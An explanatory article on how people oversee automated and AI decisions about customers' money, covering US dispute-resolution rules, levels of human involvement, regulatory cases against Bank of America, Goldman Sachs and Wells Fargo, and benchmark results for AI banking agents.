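# Human oversight of AI in financial decisions and dispute handling

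## What do AI systems decide about customers' money, and where do people come in?

Human oversight of AI in financial decisions means the ways people authorise, watch or undo what software decides about a customer's money. Banks have let software make some of these decisions for decades. They began with simple rules, added statistical models, and have lately started to connect language models to their records and payment systems, so that a program that talks with customers can also issue refunds. People are still involved at many points, but their role and their power to change a decision vary from firm to firm, and often from one step of a case to the next.

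A lender decides whether to give credit, how much and at what price. A bank checking for fraud decides whether to let a payment through, and sometimes whether to freeze the account. When a customer reports a payment as wrong or unauthorised, the bank must settle a payment dispute. Shops settle refund requests, and phone and energy companies settle complaints about bills. In an invoice dispute between businesses, a buyer holds back some of a payment because the price or quantity doesn't match the order, and the seller's accounts receivable team (the people who collect what customers owe) must decide whether to give a credit. If a debt stays unpaid, a collector decides whom to chase, what instalments to accept and how to respond to anyone who denies owing the money. The decision that closes such a case, by paying, refusing or reversing the sum, is its *resolution*.

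Oversight depends heavily on how much time there is to decide. A fraud control has only a moment to pass or block a card payment at a till, so a person cannot approve a block in advance and can only lift it afterwards. A dispute can run for weeks, so if no person looks at it in that time, the firm has chosen not to involve one.

### Rules, scores and agents

A fixed rule is an instruction such as "if the claim is over $500 and the account is less than 30 days old, refuse". A person writes it, anyone can read it, and it gives the same result for the same facts. But it ignores anything its author left out, so this rule treats a customer with a police report the same as one with a bad excuse.

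To produce a statistical score, a firm fits a model to past cases, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. The model turns a new case into a number, usually an estimated probability, and staff choose the cut-off at which that number triggers an action. For a long time, most AI in banks was of this kind. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, making up 32% of reported uses. This method builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. Transformer-based models, the family that includes today's language models, made up 10%.

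An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can look up records and carry out actions such as a refund without anyone writing down each step. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes genuine agents as systems that decide how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. Mills also complains, fairly, that people now use "agentic" for older rule-based workflows with little autonomy. The drawback of agents' flexibility is that a language model can give a plausible but false answer, or answer two similar questions differently. This is tolerable in a first draft, but much less so when a bank has to show why one customer got $100 back and another with the same story did not.

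Real systems mix all of these. A rule may pick out the claims that need a closer look, a score may rank them, and an agent may then gather the documents and draft the reply. Even the firm can find it hard to say whether an AI decided a claim, so it helps to ask about one step at a time.

### One disputed payment, from report to letter

Suppose a customer in the United States opens a banking app and finds a $100 debit-card payment to a shop they have never heard of. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, governs what the bank must do next. (Credit cards come under a different rule.)

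The customer reports the payment by phone, or perhaps to a chatbot. A spoken report is enough. *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, part of the official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the bank to begin investigating promptly, without waiting for a signed statement or written confirmation. The customer doesn't have to give an account number if the bank can identify the account without it. If the report arrives more than 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing the error, the bank no longer has to follow the error procedures, but separate limits on the customer's liability for unauthorised payments still apply.

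This first conversation determines whether the procedures start. They start if the customer denies making a payment, which asserts an error, but not if the customer only asks whether a payment has gone through. Software can sort most of the clear messages correctly, but "what is this $100?" could be either. If the chatbot files it as a routine enquiry, the investigation never begins and no deadline starts to run. A call handler or a well-designed agent can ask one more question to find out what the customer means.

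Next, the bank may use software to alert the merchant automatically. The merchant can then refund the money before the dispute becomes a chargeback, the card-network procedure by which the customer's bank reclaims a payment from the merchant's bank. *The best time to stop a chargeback?* (DiGenova, 2026), written for Mastercard, which owns and sells one such alert service, puts the share of disputes that become chargebacks at about 60%. Among alerts that merchants resolved after a dispute at banks using the payments company Fiserv, 80% took less than a day. This figure covers only resolved alerts, so it doesn't show how many were never resolved.

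The bank can also simply pay. The CFPB commentary lets it make a final correction in the amount the customer claims without investigating, and documentation from Quavo, a vendor of dispute software, describes claims that the system pays automatically as soon as the case opens. This can make commercial sense for a $100 claim. DiGenova reports that a disputed payment takes the customer's bank an average of 2.5 phone calls to resolve, in addition to the paperwork.

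A bank may let software approve a customer's claim immediately, but it must carry out a reasonable investigation before it can refuse a claim by finding that no error occurred. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America was based on this requirement. The bank had used a fixed-rule fraud filter to refuse claims automatically, in place of checks such as comparing locations, viewing cash-machine footage and contacting the cardholder.

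How a bank must investigate depends on the payment. For a card purchase at a shop's terminal, the CFPB commentary requires the bank to verify the information it received when the payment went through, for example by requesting a copy of the sales receipt to check that the amount matches. If the bank has no agreement with the party that took the money, a review of its own records may be enough, but the bank must look beyond the payment instruction if other records could help. The commentary suggests checking the account's recent history, how far the payment was made from the customer's home and the places they usually go, and any relevant records held by the bank's outside contractors.

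Software is good at much of this. It can pull a year of transactions, measure the distance, and compare the receipt with the statement in seconds. An agent can write to the merchant and read the reply. A person can ring the customer to ask whether a daughter borrowed the card or whether the shop trades under another name, and then decide what to make of an answer that doesn't fit the records. An agent could ask those questions too, but somebody must first decide that it should ask them and what it may do with the answers.

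The bank has 10 business days from the customer's notice to finish its investigation, or 20 for a new account. If it needs longer, it may take up to 45 days from the notice, provided it gives provisional credit, meaning that it returns the money while the investigation continues. *Provisional Credit under Regulation E*, from America's Credit Unions, sets out this rule for the group's member institutions. The limit rises from 45 to 90 days for payments that began outside the United States, payments made soon after an account opens, and debit-card purchases from merchants. The CFPB commentary counts mail and telephone orders as merchant purchases, but not cash-machine transactions, even when the machine is inside a shop. The 90-day limit therefore applies even to an ordinary-looking case like the customer's $100 card payment.

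Provisional credit gives the customer money to use during that wait. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* explains that the bank must tell the customer the amount and date of the credit within two business days of making it, and must let the customer spend it freely. If the bank has a reasonable basis for believing that an unauthorised transfer took place, and has met the rules on customer liability, it may hold back up to $50. Our customer might therefore see only half the money at first. The bank can also take the longer period without crediting anything if it asks for written confirmation of a spoken report and does not get it within 10 business days. Timers and automatic credits are the easiest part of the process to hand to software, and doing so sacrifices no judgement as long as the software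 has the right start date and applies the exceptions.

If the bank finds an error, it must correct it, refund any fees it charged because of the error, and pay any interest due. It must also report the result, which it may do by phone, within three business days of finishing the investigation. If it finds no error, it must send a written explanation within the same three days and, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* notes, tell the customer of the right to request the documents it used. It may then take back the provisional credit. The CFPB commentary allows it to do this by, for example, notifying the customer that it will debit the account five business days later, on a stated date.

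A language model can write a refusal letter very well, which is useful but also a little worrying, because the letter can give reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. If the refusal was based on a score, the model can still write a fluent paragraph about "inconsistencies in the transaction history". A person's last chance to act before the refusal reaches the customer is to read the letter alongside the evidence. After that, the customer has to object, and the firm decides whether the objection leads to an escalation, in which the system passes the case to a person.

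### Five places for a person to stand

"A human is involved" could describe almost any version of this story. Mills offers a more exact vocabulary, a scale of five human roles that draws on a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The human does less of the work at each step. Applied to the $100 dispute, the scale looks like this:

| Human role | Who does what, in Mills's scheme | The $100 dispute |
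|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person works and uses AI as a tool on demand | A clerk asks for a summary of the account's recent payments, then investigates |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | The clerk requests the receipt, the system compares it with the records, and they settle the next step between them |
| Consultant | AI leads and the person gives guidance | The system runs the investigation and asks the clerk how to treat a mismatched address |
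| Approver | AI prepares the action and the person authorises key steps | The system drafts a refusal, which has no effect until the clerk signs it off |
| Observer | AI acts within limits set in advance and the person monitors outcomes | The system resolves claims of up to $100 while a supervisor watches totals and samples cases |

Mills describes the middle row in two ways. The executive summary makes the AI sound like the consultant, because it compares options and makes recommendations "while the human decides". In the diagram and the later chapters, the AI leads and the human guides it. The second reading fits a scale of shrinking human control better, since a person who makes the decision has at least as much say as one who signs off on it. A policy document that uses "human as consultant" could mean either, so readers may need to check which one the writer meant.

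For decisions about money, the important distinction is whether the person is an approver or an observer. If an approver does nothing, the case waits, but if an observer does nothing, the refund or refusal goes out anyway and the observer can only catch a mistake later.

Strictly, a "human in the loop" is an approver, without whom the process cannot finish. People also use the phrase loosely for the operator, the collaborator and the consultant, who all take part before anything happens. A "human on the loop" is an observer, who does not take part beforehand. A bank that promises a human in the loop is using the wrong term if it only has a supervisor looking at a dashboard on Friday.

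People can have several roles in one dispute. For example, the bank might let software grant provisional credit with a supervisor as observer, but require an approver for every refusal. Mills expects retail finance to go roughly this way, with more automation for routine, easily reversed steps and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or matter to the customer's outcome. A person can hold the role of approver without reading carefully what they approve.

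### Wrong denials, wrong grants and failures of process

A *wrong denial* refuses a customer something they were owed, as when the stranger did use the card but the bank doesn't return the $100. A *wrong grant* pays or credits someone who was not owed it, as when the customer made the purchase and forgot, or lied. A *failure of process* is a breach of the required steps, whatever the outcome. For example, the customer may eventually get the full $100 but go seven weeks without provisional credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that bank examiners have found institutions that took more than 10 business days and gave the credit late or not at all, and others that credited the disputed amount but left out the interest.

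Firms tend to notice wrong grants sooner than wrong refusals, mostly because wrong grants show up as losses in someone's accounts. For example, a hypothetical bank receives 10,000 disputes of $100 each, of which 9,000 are genuine. Its system wrongly refuses 5% of the genuine claims and wrongly pays 300 of the 1,000 unfounded ones. The wrong grants cost $30,000. That loss appears in the fraud figures if the bank bears it, but if the bank has charged it back to a merchant, the merchant has a reason to contest it and a procedure for doing so.

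The bank wrongly denies 450 customers a total of $45,000, but its books show no loss. They record these refusals together with the 700 correct ones, so all 1,150 look like money saved. About 39% of the bank's refusals are wrong, even though it treats 95% of honest customers correctly. It will find this out only if refused customers complain or someone reopens a sample of closed cases. If one in ten of the wrongly refused customers complains, the bank will learn of 45 of the 450 errors.

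Lending has a more severe form of the same blind spot. A lender sees which borrowers default but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its loan losses don't reveal when a model is too strict. Complaints, regulators, competitors and the eventual loss of good customers do push lenders to be less strict, but these pressures act more slowly than daily loss reports. A team that tunes its system to the errors it can see will therefore tend to make it stricter.

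### How much runs without a person

The newest official figures on AI in finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warn against reading these figures as a clean trend, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. Generative AI, which produces text and other content, made up 56% of all reported systems.

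The 105 firms that completed the full version of the survey answered questions about agents. About 80% had deployed them, and another 14% planned to within a year. The same share, 80%, used agents to support decisions, while 46% had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules. Another 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

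The 2% figure covers only the firms that give agents the most freedom, so people don't necessarily remain in charge at the other 98%. An agent that executes actions within predefined rules may well do so without anyone approving each one, which Mills calls an observer arrangement.

The same survey's less prominent figure on sensitive activities, such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, is a better guide to customers' money. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for these activities, even counting plans for the coming year. More firms use agents for customer communications, 16% now and 34% including planned deployments. So in British finance, as of autumn 2026, agents are considerably more likely to communicate with customers than to authorise resolutions. The survey does not cover energy companies' billing departments or ordinary businesses' accounts receivable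 teams, and there is no reason to assume they are equally cautious.

The Bank of England's 2024 survey found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, including semi-autonomous systems that leave critical or ambiguous decisions to people, and that 2% were fully autonomous. This 2% can't be compared with the 2% in the 2026 figures to show whether anything has changed, because the 2024 survey counted uses of AI and the 2026 figures count firms. Firms also rated 62% of the 2024 uses as low in importance, so the 55% is weak evidence about decisions on customers' money.

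Other surveys give very different figures, mostly because their respondents and questions differ. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI, and notes that larger firms adopt sooner. Mills cites a worldwide 2026 survey from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% were at the more advanced stages. CIO Dive reported a June 2026 finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The 93% and 2% figures can both be correct if one survey counts any autonomy and the other counts only broad autonomy.

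None of these surveys was designed to measure fixed rules. The 2024 questionnaire defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, and a fraud filter with three conditions hardly fits that definition. A bank could use such a filter to refuse thousands of claims a week, without a person reading any of them, and truthfully report that it had no autonomous AI.

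## What happens to customers when an automated resolution is wrong?

Bank of America used a filter much like this for a little over eight months during the Covid pandemic. It had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. As unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, millions of newly unemployed people sought those benefits, and criminals tried to get the money too. Through the summer, cardholders sent the bank a surge of notices of error, which are formal reports that a payment or withdrawal was wrong or unauthorised. Staff had been investigating them, but on 28 September 2020 the bank introduced an automated filter and stopped investigating any notice that met one of its three indicators.

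A single indicator was enough for the bank to record that no error had occurred, refuse the claim and freeze the card account, without considering any other evidence. The CFPB found in its 2022 order that the bank had refused about 188,000 notices in this way by 8 June 2021, which works out at roughly 5,200 a week. The CFPB classed the customers who sent these notices as wrongly refused, so the figure is close to a count of wrong denials. It may include some people who were never eligible for benefits, and the CFPB did not require the bank to compensate anyone whom a state had disqualified.

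In an internal presentation that September, bank staff acknowledged that deciding which claims were fraudulent would require "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". The volume was a real problem, since fewer than 300 contracted call-centre agents were taking such claims for the whole country. But it did not justify the bank's response, which was to treat all the flagged claims as fraudulent because it could not tell which ones were.

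The first indicator applied to "PIN enabled transactions claiming a PIN compromise", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit that Californian cardholders brought against the bank. It caught every claim about a cash-machine withdrawal, so it couldn't separate honest customers from dishonest ones. If 30% of those claims were genuine, 30% of the refusals were wrong. There was good reason to expect genuine claims because the California cards had only a magnetic stripe, which criminals can copy, while the bank had been putting more secure chips in its other debit cards since 2014. The bank says its contract with the state did not provide for chips.

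The bank also applied the filter to old cases and reversed more than 11,000 credits that it had paid to Californians after investigating their claims. Kuang Ting Chong, one of the plaintiffs, had reported a $1,000 withdrawal in a city where he did not normally use the card. On 2 September 2020, the bank wrote to tell him that his $1,000 credit was permanent. On 4 October it took the money back, which overdrew his account, and then used his incoming benefits to cover the negative balance. The CFPB found this practice abusive. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for customers who asked.

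Bank of America agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. Chong's story, like those of the other plaintiffs below, comes from a sworn statement that the court summarised before any trial. In August 2026, the judge allowed the claims of more than 100,000 Californians to go to trial, including claims for triple and punitive damages, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*, a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, quotes the judge as finding "genuine issues of fact" about whether the bank acted with malice or oppression, which leaves that question to a jury.

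### Why customers could not get out

A freeze stopped a customer from withdrawing money and the state from paying in new benefits. The CFPB found that the bank's refusal letters to Californians did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent a second letter several days after each freeze, though some customers never got one. People found out when they tried to pay, as Stephanie Moore did when buying a tyre and Lindsay McClure did at a drive-through.

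To unfreeze the account, a Californian generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), which ran the benefits, not to the bank. The bank reasoned that EDD was in a better position to check who people were, which was reasonable enough because EDD had processed their applications. But in July 2020 EDD had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it was answering and resolving 1% of calls. Bank of America knew about the strain from dozens of meetings with EDD that summer, but it did not tell EDD that it was going to introduce the filter.

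Customers had a separate way to challenge a refused claim. The bank offered in its standard refusal letter to reopen the claim if the customer phoned or wrote. Californians could not file a notice of error online or at a branch, so they had to use the phone lines, where the average wait for the claims team that autumn was over an hour. Staff sometimes told callers, wrongly, that EDD had ordered the freeze.

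Having separate routes for pursuing a claim and unfreezing an account made things worse, because each could block the other. Azuri Moon reported $1,800 in stolen withdrawals, but a representative told him that the bank could do nothing more about his claim while his account was frozen. The bank returned McClure's stolen $1,003 but paid it into her still-frozen account, so she couldn't spend it.

Customers spoke to many of this bank's employees, but none of them could review the evidence and reverse the result. Until March 2021, the only exception to the EDD requirement was for customers whose complaint of hardship reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

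On 18 March 2021, Bank of America switched from freezing accounts to blocking them, and customers could lift a block by proving their identity to the bank itself. The bank kept refusing claims based solely on the filter's results until June, when the injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred it from considering those results for the California cards.

### Apple Card disputes that never arrived

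In 2024 the CFPB issued orders against Apple and Goldman Sachs over the Apple Card, a credit card launched in August 2019. Many of the customers in that case never got a decision, whereas Bank of America made one on each claim.

Apple designed the screens where customers reported problems, and Goldman, the lender, was responsible for investigating. Customers selected the transaction on their phone, chose a reason and sent a prewritten message. In June 2020 Apple added a second form for some types of problem, behind a link labelled "We'll need a little more information about this transaction". Tens of thousands of customers did not complete it. The CFPB found that Apple failed to send their disputes to Goldman, although the first message could already count as a formal notice under Regulation Z, the US rule for credit cards. Nobody investigated, and neither company contacted the customers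 again. This went on for at least 13 months.

For a customer with a good claim, the effect was the same as a wrong denial, except that there was no refusal letter to object to. Goldman's dispute figures wouldn't have included a refusal either, so a manager reading them would have seen slightly fewer disputes that month.

Goldman also mishandled many of the disputes that did arrive. Four days before the launch, a presentation to its board described the disputes system as "not fully ready". The contract let Apple seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused, so Goldman had a strong reason to launch anyway. The CFPB found that between August 2019 and at least December 2021 Goldman sent about 145,000 resolution letters late or not at all. Some customers received a provisional credit but no letter, so they could not tell whether to pay the disputed sum to avoid interest. In tens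 of thousands of cases Goldman held people liable for payments they said were unauthorised, without a reasonable investigation. It also reported hundreds of customers to credit reference agencies over sums still in dispute.

The CFPB attributed Goldman's failures to a mix of technology, internal processes and staff mistakes, so automation was only partly to blame. According to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, Goldman had to pay $19.8 million in redress and a $45 million penalty, and Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

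### A wrong formula at Wells Fargo

When a US borrower falls behind on a mortgage, federal programmes may require the lender to consider a loan modification, which changes the terms so that the borrower can keep the home. Wells Fargo used software to work out who qualified. For years the software overstated attorneys' fees in its calculation, so the bank failed to offer modifications to some borrowers who qualified. Some of those borrowers lost their homes to foreclosure.

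The reported number of people harmed has risen over time. In August 2018 the bank disclosed about 625 refusals and 400 foreclosures, as Fox Business reported in *Wells Fargo: Mistake contributed to hundreds of foreclosures*. Three months later it raised those figures to 870 and about 545, according to Fortune (2018). These later figures, which people still usually repeat, are too low. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Supplemental Class Settlement* (2021) added 741 borrowers who fitted the original settlement's terms but were missing from the list Wells Fargo had supplied. The original settlement covered only people whose homes the bank had sold in foreclosure.

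| Date | Where the figure comes from | Wrongly refused | Lost their homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | The bank's filing, in Fox Business | About 625 | About 400 |
| November 2018 | The bank's filing, in Fortune | 870 | About 545 |
| July 2021 | Supplemental settlement, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | No total given | 741 more |
| December 2022 | Federal order, CFPB | About 3,200 mortgage accounts | Included, but with no separate figure |

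Gibbs Mura's *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit*, a page by the borrowers' lawyers, puts the original group at more than 500 people. Adding the 741 gives more than 1,200 foreclosures, over twice the bank's revised figure. The 3,200 is harder to compare because the CFPB counted every account for which the bank's process for helping borrowers in difficulty produced an incorrect result, and that may be a wider group than those refused a modification.

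People at the bank had a chance to stop this early. The CFPB found that Wells Fargo learned of the faulty calculation in late 2013, reviewed it, and concluded that it did not affect borrowers' chances of a modification. The bank tried to correct the fees anyway. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer modifications to some borrowers. This is hard to reconcile with the bank's August 2018 disclosure that the error ended in late 2015. Wells Fargo settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying the findings.

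The bank's estimate of what it owed also grew, from an initial $8 million to about $77.2 million that it was paying for this one error by the time of the CFPB's order. WBK's *Litigation Developments*, a law firm's summary, reports that some homeowners received an apology and between $5,000 and $15,000, and that the first settlement later entitled each foreclosed borrower to between $14,000 and $116,502. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Deal Paying $12 Million for Mortgage Errors Approved* (2022) covers a further settlement with more than 1,800 borrowers over the same error.

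Another case in the same CFPB order suggests that a human reviewer may not be enough to protect customers. From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo used an automated system to flag accounts with suspicious deposits for employees to review. If the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze that account and the customer's other accounts. More than a million customers lost access to their money, for at least two weeks on average. In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" and did not mention the employees, but according to its order, the flags went to them first. The order does not say how carefully they reviewed the accounts. However careful they were, freezing every account meant that even a correct suspicion about one deposit could leave a customer without access to any of their money at the bank.

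### None of this took a language model

Bank of America's filter used three fixed indicators. Apple's disputes got stuck at a step in an ordinary online form. Wells Fargo's software used a formula with a wrong number in it, and its fraud detection system was also automated, though the CFPB did not describe how that system worked. Australia's Robodebt scheme also used simple arithmetic, raising false welfare debts by averaging people's incomes.

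These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often an AI agent wrongly denies a claim. They are still relevant to agents because much of the damage came from procedures around the decision, such as an automatic freeze, a phone line that nobody answered, or a form that customers didn't know they had to finish. A firm could combine any of these with a language model. The Apple case is the closest to what firms now do with chatbots. If an agent asks a follow-up question and the customer leaves without answering, someone needs to have decided beforehand whether the dispute is now open or closed.

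Once someone finds the fault in a fixed rule, the firm can in principle search its records for everyone affected, though Wells Fargo still missed 741 people. A language model's inconsistency could spare some customers, but it would make the remaining victims harder to find.

### What customers lose

The customer's most obvious loss is the sum in dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California described five Bank of America customers' cases in the most detail, and the sums in those cases ranged from $1,000 to $8,760. Candace Koole claimed $8,760, and the bank refused her claim one business day later. It paid her 96 days after she made the claim.

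An account freeze can hold up more money than the sum in dispute. McClure was receiving about $660 in benefits every two weeks, and her account was frozen for 55 days. Assuming her benefits would have continued at that rate, the freeze held up around $2,600, more than twice the $1,003 that the thief took. On the same assumption, Moon's 91-day freeze held up about $3,900, against a theft of $1,800. Customers generally got this money in the end, so it shouldn't be added to the stolen amount as a permanent loss, but they couldn't use it to pay rent due during the freeze.

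Delay leads to further losses for customers. The CFPB found that customers with frozen accounts paid late fees and interest on other accounts and missed phone and utility bills, and that some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. It did not publish a number for any of these, so how common the worst outcomes were is unknown. In the Wells Fargo case, foreclosure was the direct result, and the court measured the loss by the equity in each home, which is the part of its value that belonged to the borrower.

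Customers can also be left with a damaged credit record, which can outlast the dispute. In the Apple case, Goldman reported customers for not paying sums they were entitled to withhold, and another lender could see the negative report without seeing the dispute. The CFPB found only that such reports "may have affected" customers' creditworthiness, and it did not trace any refused loans.

Customers also lose time. Moon spent about eleven hours on the phone over four days before he reached anyone who could take his claim. Moore called at least 15 times in under seven weeks and estimated that she was on hold for more than an hour each time, or more than 15 hours in total. She was trying to recover money that the bank had already awarded her once after an investigation.

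Emotional distress is the hardest loss to price. The first Wells Fargo settlement set aside $1 million for borrowers with severe emotional distress, according to a report on the supplemental settlement by the law firm Orrick (2021). The judge had earlier refused to let borrowers sue as a group over whether the bank's conduct was outrageous, because the answer would depend on each borrower's circumstances (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Motion for Class Certification*, 2020). That reasoning is legally sensible, but it means people generally have to prove this kind of harm individually.

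Finally, some customers give up. The best evidence comes from the Apple Card forms, where tens of thousands of people began a dispute and did not finish it. Some had probably recognised the charge or sorted things out with the shop. Others must have thought they had already done what was necessary, and the CFPB found that neither company took the steps needed to tell them otherwise.

### Who suffers most, and what the firm doesn't see

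How much harm an error does depends on what else the customer has to fall back on. Someone with savings and a second bank account can get through a two-week freeze with a few phone calls. The people whose cards Bank of America froze had, almost by definition, lost their wages, and many of them lived on the benefits on those cards. Wells Fargo also froze customers' other accounts, which took away their most obvious backup. Its mortgage error could affect only borrowers who were already in financial trouble, since other borrowers don't need loan modifications.

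Customers also didn't get help equally. All five Bank of America customers described above got their money back after a lawsuit began, and McClure's letter is dated the day after she sued. Their cases suggest that the bank could resolve a claim quickly when it had a reason to look at one, although the five don't represent the average cardholder because lawyers choose lead plaintiffs carefully. In the Wells Fargo case, the judge noted that many borrowers could not have afforded the evidence and experts needed to sue alone.

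Very little of this harm appears in the accounts of the firm that made the error. The late fee goes to another bank, and the eviction is in a landlord's records. Even figures that seem to measure customers' trouble can miss the worst of it. Call centres commonly report the average speed of answer, which the court in the Bank of America case described as the time a customer waits before someone answers. A caller who hangs up after 90 minutes never gets an answer, so that definition excludes the wait. The plaintiffs' expert cited a survey of 214 call centres in 2020 that put the average speed of answer at 1.25 minutes.

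Abandoned claims make the system look better than it is. When customers give up, disputes and appeals both fall. A firm that judges its filter by how many refusals it later reverses will conclude that the filter is accurate, because it doesn't count the wrong refusals that customers gave up contesting.

A firm can do better by searching its own records for people who never complained, which is roughly what Wells Fargo tried to do with its list of affected borrowers. But if whoever defines the search misunderstands the fault, the list will be wrong in the same way. The CFPB's order describes another error, in which Wells Fargo recorded about 190 living borrowers as dead and so did not assess them for a modification. A search of refused applications would miss these borrowers because they had never been refused.

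### What it costs to pay the wrong people

Bank of America was dealing with real fraud. In *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, the CFPB acknowledged that thieves were taking money from genuine cardholders, and that "a significant number" of criminals had obtained benefits and then filed false error claims to get more. A bank official cited an estimate by California's State Auditor of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims as of January 2021. That figure explains why the bank's fraud team was alarmed, but it overstates what the filter could have saved, because most of it is fraud against the benefits system itself and would not have reached the bank as disputed withdrawals.

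The bank contends that everyone in the lawsuit has already received full compensation, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. Perera (2026) reported in *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* that the bank asked the court in June 2026 to break up the group of claimants, citing new evidence of benefits fraud. If many of those claimants committed fraud, fewer of the denials would have been wrong. In August 2026, the judge still let the main claims go forward.

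Wrongly granting a claim hurts people outside the bank as well. If a customer falsely denies buying a pair of shoes and the bank reclaims the payment, the shop loses both the shoes and the money. If the bank absorbs the loss instead, it will try to recover it through fees or stricter rules, which affect its other customers. False claims also take up investigators' time while honest customers wait.

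Suppose 1,000 people each report a $1,000 theft, and 600 of them are lying. A bank that pays everyone loses $600,000 to the liars. If it refuses everyone, it keeps $400,000 that belongs to honest customers. Refusing everyone is the smaller mistake in dollars, and I suspect many fraud teams reason roughly like this, but the comparison ignores who can bear the loss. A large bank can cover $600,000 from its earnings, while each of the 400 honest customers is short $1,000 at a bad moment. If the bank also freezes their accounts, they face late fees and missed rent as well.

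In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act settles part of this question by giving the bank the burden of proving that the customer authorised a disputed transfer. That rule was already in force when the bank designed its filter, though it may seem too generous to customers during a wave of fraud.

Investigating properly might even have cost the bank less. The CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it a total of $225 million. That is nearly $1,200 for each of the 188,000 notices, before any compensation, and would pay for a lot of phone calls and camera footage. The comparison is a little unfair, since the fines also covered other failings and the bank would have needed time to hire and train investigators. But it could have started with the claims where its own records already contained useful evidence. McClure's stolen money, for example, came out of a machine about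 127 miles from where she was at the time.

Automatic controls can also protect customers if they act in time. A thief withdrew $1,000 a day from Koole's account for eight days and $760 on the ninth. An automatic stop on the second or third day would have saved most of the money. Bank of America froze the account only after she noticed and reported the theft, when the balance was $8.37. The freeze protected almost nothing and kept her from new benefits for 77 days.

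Firms also have milder options than freezing a whole account. Wells Fargo eventually began holding only the suspicious deposit where it could, leaving the rest of the account open. This still delays an honest customer's cheque, but the customer can buy groceries while the bank checks whether its suspicion was right.

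## How well do AI agents handle disputes and refunds?

Unlike Bank of America's filter, AI agents can read a customer's account of what happened, look up the payment, ask questions and issue a credit. Firms seldom publish how often their agents resolve cases incorrectly, so most of the public evidence comes from researchers who test agents in simulated banks.

### A simulated customer and a simulated bank

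Many of these tests follow τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test designed by a company that sells customer-service agents. Researchers build a small database of customers, accounts and payments, and write tools that let an agent read or change it. A second language model plays the customer, working from a goal and private facts, such as which payment is wrong. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state a correct resolution would have produced, so an agent that credits $60 instead of $40 fails even if it was polite.

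*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to banking. The agent has to search 698 documents of product terms and internal procedures, and it can use some tools only after finding the document that mentions them. The average task needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The researchers script some of the customer's behaviour. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer then remembers finding one in a jacket pocket.

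A simulated customer can also make mistakes that unfairly count against the agent. Two annotators who knew customer-service work read 194 of the conversations and found only four in which the customer's error could have made the task impossible. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these customers are simpler than real ones and don't write in dialect, broken grammar or half-finished thoughts, which is a bigger weakness.

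When the test came out in March 2026, the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks at the first attempt. *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. The newest scores are on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Qwen3.8 Max leads it with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). Some of the improvement may come from better search tools, since Sierra gave the agents a wider choice of them than they had in the original test. The best score has roughly doubled within the year, but the leading agent still fails about half the tasks.

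Agents do much better in the older τ-bench settings. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* recorded a score of 80.0% on airline bookings for GPT-5.1, which is older than any of the models above. Agents are given the rules in the airline tasks but have to find them in the bank tasks. Finding them is only part of the difficulty, because the best score was still only 39.7% when Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed.

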